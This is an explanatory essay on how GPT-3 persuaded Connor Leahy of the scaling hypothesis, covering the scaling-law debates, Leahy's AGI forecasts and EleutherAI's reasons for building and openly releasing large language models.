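# Connor Leahy and the scaling hypothesis after GPT-3

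## What was the scaling hypothesis, and how did GPT-3 win Leahy over?

Connor Leahy is an AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in July 2020 to build an open copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and now campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. GPT-3 persuaded Leahy to take seriously the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if their makers build them large enough and give them enough data and computing power. On this view, scaling leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

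### How a language model learns

A model like GPT-3 predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. After "hello, my name is", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, with some going to "John", some to "Mary" and almost none to "of". A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make that token a little more likely. Pretraining repeats this process over billions of tokens and requires only text, without human labels.

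Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one in ten, the loss on that token is 2.3; at one in five, it is 1.6.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

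### What GPT-3 showed

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3, which was 117 times larger, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and described their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the earlier one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists only one difference in architecture, in the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each layer of the network can use. The training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3.

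GPT-3 was surprising because people could use it for a task without training it on that task first. Until then, developers usually trained a pretrained model further on thousands of labelled examples of the task they cared about. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged, wrote an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, and let the model continue the text. For example, if the prompt listed a few English words with their French translations and ended with another English word, the model would continue with a French word. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability as mostly absent in GPT-2.

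To measure the effect of size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. In a toy task that involved removing stray symbols from a word, the larger models gained far more from each added example than the small ones did. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several, a few points below the best specially trained systems. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was a new best, ahead of models that had extra training for the task and, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult.

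The paper reported that GPT-3 did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension tests. It also said that the average across 42 benchmarks was not a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". So the evidence for a general ability that grows with size was broad but rather uneven.

### The scaling laws

GPT-3 followed a forecast. Four months earlier Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained a long series of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their loss:

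$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula applies when the model has ample data and trains until it stops improving. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which cuts it by about 5%.

For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 the sum is 117 to the power −0.076, which is about 0.70. A 117-fold increase in size should therefore cut the loss by about 30%. Put the two parameter counts into the formula and the loss goes from 2.3 to 1.6, so the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from one in ten to one in five. (The absolute values depend on the text and on how one cuts it into tokens. The ratio depends only on the exponent.)

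One can read that result as disappointing, since a hundredfold increase in size yields only a doubling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that with exponents this small, large increases in resources produce modest gains. It treats scaling laws as local fits to data, whose slopes may differ elsewhere. The regularity of the trend impressed the optimists. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it breaking at the upper end of their range, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

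"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended putting most of a growing compute budget into model size, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text.

That advice was wrong. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported on more than 400 training runs. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. By this standard GPT-3, which was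 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, was far too big for its training data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as GPT-3 to the 2020 advice.

Part of the disagreement came from how the two studies counted parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2020 study left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, while the 2022 study counted all parameters. That table is a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a big one, so leaving it out can skew a trend fitted to small models.

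The correction changed how models should be scaled but not the main finding, that more compute, used well, lowers the loss. It did undercut one of Leahy's estimates. In a 2021 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 033*), Leahy judged that EleutherAI's own collection of 800 gigabytes of text should be enough for a model of one to ten trillion parameters. At the ratio of bytes to tokens in Kaplan's data, 800 gigabytes is about 190 billion tokens. One pass through them would give even a one-trillion-parameter model only about 0.2 tokens per parameter, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's ratio, which was already too low.

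### From a law about loss to a claim about intelligence

A scaling law forecasts a model's prediction error, but not whether the model will be able to do arithmetic or translate, let alone whether it will be generally intelligent. The scaling hypothesis extends the forecast to these abilities. Its best-known statement is the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who follows machine learning closely. On this view, intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale nobody had yet reached.

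Branwen suggested a mechanism, though researchers were still heavily debating the questions involved. A big network holds a vast number of possible sub-models, and early in training the ones that memorise do best, because memorising is quick. But the internet contains so many sums that a sub-model storing them all would have to be enormous, while one that adds can stay small and also get new sums right. With enough data and a large enough network, training should settle on the second kind. The same reasoning might explain few-shot learning, because text full of slightly different tasks favours a general procedure for learning new tasks.

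The essay's main evidence was GPT-3. Branwen had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, making further growth hard to justify, but they had not. Training had cost about five million dollars, a lot for a machine-learning project but very little for a government, so there was room to go a hundred or a thousand times further. Yet Branwen admitted that nobody could forecast which abilities each further drop in loss would bring. Although the smooth curve was well measured, the prediction that it would lead to AGI was an extrapolation from a few striking surprises.

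According to believers in scaling, GPT-3 left many researchers unimpressed. Branwen wrote at the time of "remarkably little interest from researchers". In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled much scoffing at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger for moderate gains on benchmarks. EleutherAI, in a jokey history written for its first anniversary, described "the entire ML world" as unimpressed. Leahy said on The Jim Rutt Show that before GPT-3, scaling "was widely considered to be a joke", and that the usual view was that smarter architectures were needed.

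These witnesses had all backed scaling early, and people who turn out to be in a winning minority may remember it as smaller than it was. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from more parameters and data, and that several expected the trend to continue. Branwen also says that opinion warmed within half a year, by which time people had tried the model and the paper had won a Best Paper award. The cool reception seems to have been real but brief, and it was fairly reasonable for anyone who had only the benchmark scores to go on.

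### Leahy's change of mind

It is hard to establish how sceptical Leahy had been beforehand. One chapter of *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (November 2020), a two-hour episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, is titled "Connor thought DL was dead in 2017". DL is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The title suggests a sharp reversal, but it gives no reasons, and a chapter label is weak evidence of what Leahy believed.

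"My jaw just dropped," Leahy said of the GPT-3 paper a year later on The Jim Rutt Show, according to a rough transcript that neither side revised. Leahy was most shocked by how much had come from making essentially the same design a hundred times larger. A model trained only to predict text could now do complicated things that nobody had engineered into it, and performance rose smoothly with the resources put in. Leahy acknowledged that much of this judgment rested on hunches and that researchers differ in taste about what matters. Whether the scaling laws would hold up was one of the questions Leahy wanted to study.

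Using GPT-3 seems to have persuaded Leahy as much as reading about it did. A friend of his was making a video game and needed names for its characters. GPT-2 users had to supply sample names and hope the model would continue the list, but GPT-3 could usually produce a sensible list from a description of the game and a request for characters. Leahy also cited two friends who found that GPT-3 translated better when the prompt attributed the translation to a "masterful" French translator. His explanation was that the model imitates whatever kind of writer the text implies, so a prompt that implies an expert gets better work.

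This helps to explain why Leahy and the sceptics could look at the same model and disagree. Leahy said that the smallest and largest versions differed by only about four percentage points on some tests, but that the difference felt huge in use. Branwen made the same complaint about the standard benchmarks. Such impressions are weak evidence, however. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the versions it offered to outside users, so Leahy was partly guessing which sizes he was comparing. Even if a model is much more pleasant to work with, that does not show that the trend leads to general intelligence.

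EleutherAI began amid this enthusiasm, by every account as a joke. In the summer of 2020 Leahy was passing the time on a Discord server run by Shawn Presser, another AI enthusiast, when a new paper made training very large models seem almost possible. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast, Leahy recalls asking whether it wouldn't be fun to try. The Open Source Initiative's summary of the episode has a bolder version, "let's give OpenAI a run for their money". A user called bmk answered "this but unironically", and that wording is not in doubt because EleutherAI reproduced the reply.

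Leahy still had generous access to Google's AI chips from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. The friends filled Presser's channels with their plans, then opened their own server, LibreAI, which they soon renamed EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. They did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and, according to the group's history, they "didn't exactly have anything better to do".

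## How confident was Leahy that scaling would reach general intelligence?

By June 2021 Leahy thought models like GPT-3 might lead to AGI, but he gave only a 10 to 30% chance that the first transformative AI would just be a much larger model of that kind. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some accounts from the period make him sound much more certain, partly because interviewers, not Leahy, wrote the boldest lines.

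### What Leahy said, and when

Leahy appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk on 1 November 2020, in the episode *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*. The hosts wrote in their summary that Leahy "thinks that the singularity or intelligence explosion is near", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors. They also reported that he compared AGI to climate change, but with a shorter deadline and worse consequences. They titled one chapter "Why is GPT-3 as intelligent as a human", a stronger claim than anything Leahy told the interviewer Jim Rutt the next year.

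A week later Leahy returned for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020), which has a chapter called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". The title doesn't specify who had changed their minds, or about what. The hosts then interviewed Leahy and two critics of language models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Walid Saba, for Machine Learning Talk's *We Got Access To GPT-3!* That December, in New Savanna's *What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020), a blogger recommended a three-hour discussion of GPT-3 and called Leahy "a true believer in machine learning". The blogger agreed with Leahy that people should take GPT-3 seriously, but doubted that Leahy could explain what it might reveal about the universe.

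On 21 January 2021, Christoph Schuhmann published an interview with Leahy that lasts almost three and a half hours. The chapter list in *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* includes chapters on what human-level AI could look like and on Leahy's reasons for his forecast, but it gives no date or probability.

The numbers come from the unrevised transcripts of two conversations with Rutt in June and July 2021. Rutt opened the first by recalling that someone on Twitter had recommended Leahy as "our deep learning absolutist". Rutt said Leahy had replied, "well, not quite so much as all that". Leahy guessed that the label came from his past remarks about GPT-3, and he still thought people greatly underestimated its power.

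Leahy made his most precise claim near the end of that conversation on The Jim Rutt Show. He said that for the first time in his life he saw "a direct path to AGI", if the scaling laws held and worked for different kinds of data. He put the chance that the first transformative AI would be just a very large pretrained system of this kind, made with existing tools, at "like 10 to 30%", but cautioned about unknown unknowns.

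In July, Jim Rutt asked Leahy on The Jim Rutt Show when AI would reach AGI (*Transcript of Currents 038*). Leahy answered that his timelines were "on the order of five to 15 years", or roughly 2026 to 2036. He said that five years earlier, any plan for AGI had contained steps where he could only write "insert magic here", but that he could now see at least a potential solution for every part. Rutt preferred the 30 or 40 years that he took to be the expert consensus.

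These statements are consistent. Leahy thought AGI was probably close and that plain scaling was one serious way to get there, though more likely than not something else would get there first. His 10 to 30% was therefore the chance that scaling would get there first, not the chance of AGI or of scaling eventually working. In July he conceded that such priors are basically guesses. He also had a professional stake, because he worked at Aleph Alpha, a German startup that was building GPT-type models to sell. In *why release a large language model*, EleutherAI's members similarly took "extremely seriously" the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, but they gave no number.

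### Would lower loss mean more intelligence?

Leahy based his view mainly on the scaling laws, a smooth relationship that OpenAI's researchers had found between resources and performance over about four orders of magnitude. He told Rutt that because of these laws, what works in a small model usually works in a large one, so EleutherAI could test many designs on small models. Rutt, who had seen many supposed power laws at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, said that they often hold in the middle of their range and fail at the ends. Leahy was right to claim the relationship only for the range that researchers had studied, but his path to AGI needed it to hold far beyond that range.

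Even if they did hold, intelligence might not follow. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, the part that no model could predict.
3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities, because text contains traces of nearly everything people can do. To predict a textbook on advanced geometry, for example, it would need to know the geometry.
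4. Each affordable drop in loss makes the model smarter by enough to matter.

The essay accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. A model might need ten times the resources to become noticeably smarter, or it might need 10^100 times. The abilities that matter for AGI might all depend on the last small reduction in loss before only pure randomness remains. The scaling laws give some reason for this worry, since by the 2020 formula, halving the loss through size alone takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

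The enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, but nost argued that nobody had measured this properly. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 working from a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller, did after ordinary training on the task. Either prompting had failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little. To find out, researchers would have to train GPT-3 on the task or build it into an agent that earns rewards for success, much as one tests a mouse by putting food at the end of a maze.

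Prompts can also exaggerate the gains from size, because a larger model may score better by being better at guessing what the tester wants. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, found that without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 often failed to attempt a translation at all, for instance by repeating the French phrase it was supposed to translate. GPT-3 seemed to be able to translate already and to use the examples to identify the task. nost gave a list of US presidents to small models that supposedly could not tell the first president from the second, and the right name was often among their ten best guesses.

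Nost expected bigger models to do the same things more reliably, without becoming smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. Nost thought larger models would go longer between such failures, but that the failures would be just as bad.

In a comment on the essay, janus gave the best answer, which concerns tasks with many steps. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, it almost never finishes the task. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes about 90% of the time. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore take a model from almost never finishing a task to usually finishing it. In reply, nost said that writing ordinary text also takes many steps and yet improves smoothly, but granted that the argument holds when a model's accuracy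 is passing through the right range.

By the time the essay appeared in November 2021, nost no longer endorsed all of it and had added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Performance on two of the tasks had jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The essay was right that the fourth step lacked good evidence, but it gave no good evidence that the step was false.

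### Images, brains and surprises

Leahy also argued that the scaling laws applied beyond text. Researchers had found similar curves for images, mathematics, sound and video, and one architecture could handle all of them. He told Rutt in July that people become intelligent using what they take in through their eyes, ears and skin, so the default assumption should be that enough of the same kinds of data could train a system as intelligent as a human. He thought it more plausible than most people did that language alone would be enough, but he called that a hypothesis and said he was not sure of it.

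Rutt described himself as "somewhat of a skeptic" about how far language models would go. At the end of the first interview he promised to explain why, but he gave no detailed argument in the second. He found Leahy's case for using several kinds of data closer to his own view. Marcus had a more basic objection. In August 2020 he and Davis wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model "has no idea what it's talking about" (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Marcus later allowed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*. He attributed the improvement to more data about how people use words, and saw no sign that the model had acquired a cognitive model of the world. If Marcus was right, video would only add another kind of surface pattern. Saba's part of the joint episode also covered whether recognising patterns amounts to understanding.

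*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay from around the start of 2022, makes a more technical version of the objection. It suggests that networks like GPT-3 work by interpolation, filling in between the examples they were trained on, and so cannot find a rule that holds beyond them. A network trained on points from the curve y = x² fits them closely but goes wrong outside their range. On physics questions at about high-school level, GPT-3 got 35% right, where guessing would get 25%. One commenter replied that no network is trained on nearly enough data to interpolate between raw inputs. If networks instead interpolate in an abstract space they have learned, that may not limit them much.

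Leahy said prompts matter because GPT-3 imitates whatever writer the text implies. This might also explain examples of the model producing nonsense, since a foolish answer could be a faithful imitation of a foolish writer. nost similarly said that results from prompting tend to understate a model's knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who applied it freely could excuse any failure.

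Leahy put less weight on the comparison with the brain. He said a human brain is "just a scaled up chimp brain", with the same parts and three times the size. He called the link to neural networks a hunch and said it was not central to his case. At most, the comparison suggests that size matters a great deal once the parts are right, but the dispute was about whether a text predictor has the right parts. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* also mentions that some networks, oddly and unlike brains, get worse for a while as they receive more training data.

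Leahy could not have predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do, and did not know what a model with a trillion or a quadrillion parameters might do. He saw some chance that a quadrillion-parameter model would act like a paperclip maximiser if somebody connected it to the world and told it that it was one. The paperclip maximiser is a standard thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything in order to make paperclips. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution but a weaker reason to expect AGI, because someone who cannot predict a model's abilities also cannot rule out that they will be disappointing.

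In notes from a conversation with Leahy in the same period, Inverted Passion's *Artificial general intelligence is risky by default* calls GPT-3 "exponentially better" than GPT-2. Those seem to be the interviewer's words, and the mathematics is backwards, because under the scaling laws each further drop in loss requires a larger increase in scale than the last.

### A world model for a simple agent

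Leahy's last argument did not require a language model to become an AGI by itself. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, he had said that a large enough transformer could be the world model for an otherwise simple agent. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, which is very slow if it has to learn how the world works from scratch. If it could consult a model that could already predict what usually happens next, it might quickly learn to do dangerous things. Leahy was probably working on the idea by late 2020, because one chapter of his interview in the episode with Marcus and Saba ends with the words "RL controller on top?"

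The essay calls this "a super important point", even though its author was sceptical of scaling because models of the time were bad at chaining steps together in new ways. OpenAI's programming model Codex, for instance, did much worse as the number of operations in a task grew. nost raised the related problem that people had to fiddle with prompts to get good work out of GPT-3, and nobody knew how an agent that understood no language would do so. Yet nost thought that language models might end up as parts of an AGI, so the two camps were close on this point.

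Leahy also expected that general intelligence would take more than scale. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the compute needed for training grew with the square of that window. He told Rutt in June that the field seemed due for a scientific breakthrough in long-term memory, perhaps "some kind of scratch pad".

### How the claims had fared by late 2026

The forecasts that language models would never reason have failed. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic said in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that the model found the algorithm's core without human input. A month later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in "Lean verification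 of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). It is hard to describe either result as filling in between known examples. Marcus had said in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (November 2021) that people should stop putting all their attention on such models because they were not the right solution. nost had predicted that little would come of their abstract reasoning.

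But AI still can't do the full range of human intellectual work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in "Remote Labor Index", found that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reported 41.3%, which still means failure on most projects. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

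Pretraining on more text with more compute produced the underlying models, but much of the later improvement in reasoning came from using compute for something other than a larger text predictor. Developers have the pretrained model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The model also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In "Learning to Reason with LLMs", OpenAI (September 2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a hard US school mathematics competition, while o1, which was trained this way, solved 74%. OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, so the comparison is imperfect, but o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason.

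This result bears on both sides of the old argument. Reinforcement learning plays the role of the food in nost's maze analogy, and models turned out to be capable of far more than their prompted answers had suggested. Leahy's idea of a simple agent on top of a large model also came close to what happened, although developers mostly train the language model itself to act instead of attaching a separate agent.

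Pretraining has not hit a wall. OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) records how well the company's base models predict its own code. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used that record in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. An acceleration of that size points to better training methods as well as bigger budgets, though the speed alone doesn't show how much each contributed. It also casts doubt on the host's claim, summarizing a Marcus interview in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, that the "just scale it" hypothesis is "quietly being abandoned". The claim is fair if the hypothesis means that pretraining is all anyone needs, but laboratories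 have plainly not given up on pretraining.

Leahy's window of five to 15 years opened in July 2026, and current progress makes it look far better than the 30 or 40 years that Rutt favoured. His estimate of 10 to 30% is harder to judge, because no AI has yet changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and because it depends on what counts as a system "of this kind". If the phrase means a model that has only been pretrained, the leading systems no longer fit it, which is the outcome Leahy thought more likely. If it includes a large pretrained transformer that was then trained to reason and act through reinforcement learning, his estimate now looks too low.

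## Why did a belief in dangerous scaling lead EleutherAI to build large models?

Leahy thought that scaling up models like GPT-3 might end in catastrophe, yet he helped build such models and give them away. EleutherAI's members argued that their belief in scaling was a reason for building and releasing them. If larger models were going to become dangerous, safety researchers needed large ones to study soon. And if anyone with enough money could build them, keeping a copy of GPT-3 private would not protect anyone. Leahy had faced a similar choice about releasing a model in 2019 and decided against it.

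### The GPT-2 replica that Leahy withheld

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as its reason.

Leahy, then a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built a full-size model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the blog post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that it had taken about 200 hours of work and only 600 to 800 euros, because Google let him use its AI chips for free. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and he explained his thinking in a long essay on 6 June (Leahy, 2019). On 13 June, however, he announced that he would keep the model private.

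By then he knew the model was poor. In *Addendum*, posted the same day, he compared its perplexity with that of OpenAI's model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, OpenAI's model scored 8.6 and Leahy's 109. Leahy doubted his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He withheld it anyway, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

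An argument about precedent persuaded Leahy. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was probably harmless but some later model would not be, so developers should start discussing responsible release early. He still thought OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-2, but he felt he had been shaming people with reasonable security concerns. Michaël Trazzi, who later interviewed Leahy, credits people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, with convincing Leahy that release would set a "bad precedent". OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) mentions only "discussion with researchers".

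Despite Leahy's restraint, two master's students at Brown University published their own replica that August. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. OpenAI released its full model in November.

### The case for release

EleutherAI defended its plan to copy GPT-3 in the 2021 post *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The post is written on behalf of the group and mentions Leahy in the third person, so the wording may not be his.

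If the first transformative AI turned out to be a scaled-up transformer, researchers could learn about future dangerous systems by studying today's models. But some of that work requires a large model, because certain abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, become noticeable only at larger sizes. It also requires access to the model's parameters. OpenAI let customers send text to GPT-3 and read its replies, but interpretability researchers need to examine what happens inside the network. Leahy told Rutt that his own safety research was stuck for lack of this access, since smaller models were too messy to show what he wanted to study.

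EleutherAI was "quite confident" that models of that size could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. That is a reasonable inference about a copy of GPT-3, but it doesn't rule out lesser harms. Publishing a model's parameters also makes misuse harder to stop, because nobody can recall them, whereas OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused its model.

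EleutherAI then argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. If the scaling laws held, well-funded groups could follow by spending more money, and several already had. OpenAI had estimated that its lead over imitators was six months at best. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. These percentages are rhetorical, since EleutherAI's post offers no calculation for them.

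When discussing disinformation, EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text". Society had not responded to faked pictures by banning Photoshop, and troll farms were already a cheap source of disinformation. The group concluded that releasing its models would do more good than harm.

EleutherAI did say it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do. But that is nearly 6,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gives no rule for models in between.

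Leo Gao (2021), in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, explained why that gap matters. Gao, an EleutherAI member who stressed that the views were personal, described two ways scaling might go. In the first, models spend their capacity on shallow patterns such as grammar, place names and typical typing errors, and never reason well enough to be dangerous. In the second, they eventually run out of shallow patterns to learn, and their reasoning then improves quickly. The loss curve might look the same throughout, so there would be very little warning.

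This possibility strengthens the case for starting safety research early. One of Gao's proposals was to find a large model's internal representation of human values and use it to guide another AI. Gao gave this idea roughly a 10% chance of working. But sudden jumps would make it hard to know which model is the last safe one to publish. EleutherAI's argument is therefore strongest for models well behind those already in use.

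### The charge against OpenAI

Leahy blamed OpenAI for the greater danger. In his first interview with Rutt, he said that "the most dangerous thing that they did" was to tell the world that scaling was possible. Anyone could now do the same by buying more chips, and OpenAI had sped up a race in which safety research was lagging. He no longer trusted the company. He thought it had become far too commercial and was unhappy that many of its safety researchers had left, but he still saw its cap on investors' returns as a sign of good faith.

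This charge is consistent with the case for release. If the dangerous part of GPT-3 was the news that scaling worked, then a smaller copy published later would reveal little. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about what drives progress in AI capabilities and cites Leahy, who was one of the paper's 17 authors.

But EleutherAI also publicized scaling, through its volunteers' spare-time effort to copy GPT-3 and through Leahy's podcast appearances. The group's influence was surely much smaller than OpenAI's, but by Leahy's own reasoning it was harmful.

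The precedent argument from 2019 is harder to reconcile with releasing large models. It did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so showing that models of GPT-3's size were safe could not answer it. EleutherAI needed to explain why its example would not encourage others to publish more dangerous models later. The quadrillion-parameter limit was a partial answer. Black and colleagues added that their case depended "crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urged other developers to think carefully about their own.

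### What EleutherAI built

EleutherAI aimed for 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, but its largest model was about a ninth of that.

| Release | Date | Size | Share of GPT-3's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | 1 January 2021 | about 800 gigabytes | – |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | 0.7% and 1.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | 3.4% |
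| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | 11% |

The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, computer code and web pages. EleutherAI built it because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. The GPT-Neo models were practice runs, and EleutherAI says it left them in storage for months before getting around to releasing them.

Google's donated chips were not enough to train a full-size model. In January 2021 EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would provide the hardware. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, publish the model's parameters and make a compressed version that was easier to run. A global chip shortage delayed the work, but the group eventually trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 graphics processors.

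On LAMBADA, GPT-NeoX-20B guessed the last word correctly 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the largest GPT-3. Other results complicated EleutherAI's claim about size. Five examples in the prompt raised average scores by 6.0 percentage points for GPT-NeoX-20B and 5.3 for GPT-J-6B, but by only 1.8 for a 13-billion-parameter model from another group. Black and colleagues suspected that EleutherAI's training text explained the difference. If so, researchers could use smaller models to study at least some of the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

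In its 2021 post, EleutherAI argued that if unpaid volunteers could build a model like GPT-3, "just about anyone can". The volunteers didn't manage it, so that argument was too strong. But the group was right about well-funded developers. When Black and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-NeoX-20B was the 13th-largest model of its type, and the only larger one open to the public was GPT-3, through OpenAI's paid service.

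### Did open release speed up dangerous progress?

Critics of open release worry that it helps everyone, including people who care little about safety. Black and colleagues conceded that their model might speed up capabilities research but expected the effect to be small. They argued that the most aggressive laboratories already had better models, so researchers with less money would benefit most. They also objected that the companies warning against release kept using such models themselves.

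Later estimates partly support them. A researcher who compared nine GPT-3-like models was 90% confident that publishing training code long after the original model let the leading developers finish their next models at most a month sooner. Less experienced groups had more to gain. The researcher guessed that if OpenAI had published its code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, but Meta would have finished its own copy of GPT-3 only two weeks sooner. These figures are one person's judgment, but the pattern is plausible because a leading laboratory has little to learn from an older, weaker model.

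The groups that benefited included companies building large models. Meta used part of the Pile to train its copy of GPT-3. Black and colleagues report that Jurassic-1, a commercial model larger than any of EleutherAI's, was also trained on the Pile. EleutherAI's defence of release was mostly about models, but its dataset may have helped other developers more than its models did.

Open release also made misuse easier. The Algorithmic Bridge recounts that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on three and a half years of posts from a notoriously toxic 4chan board, then deployed it there as a prank. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *EleutherAI* that the group could review its major releases but couldn't check every discussion on its open server for potentially harmful ideas.

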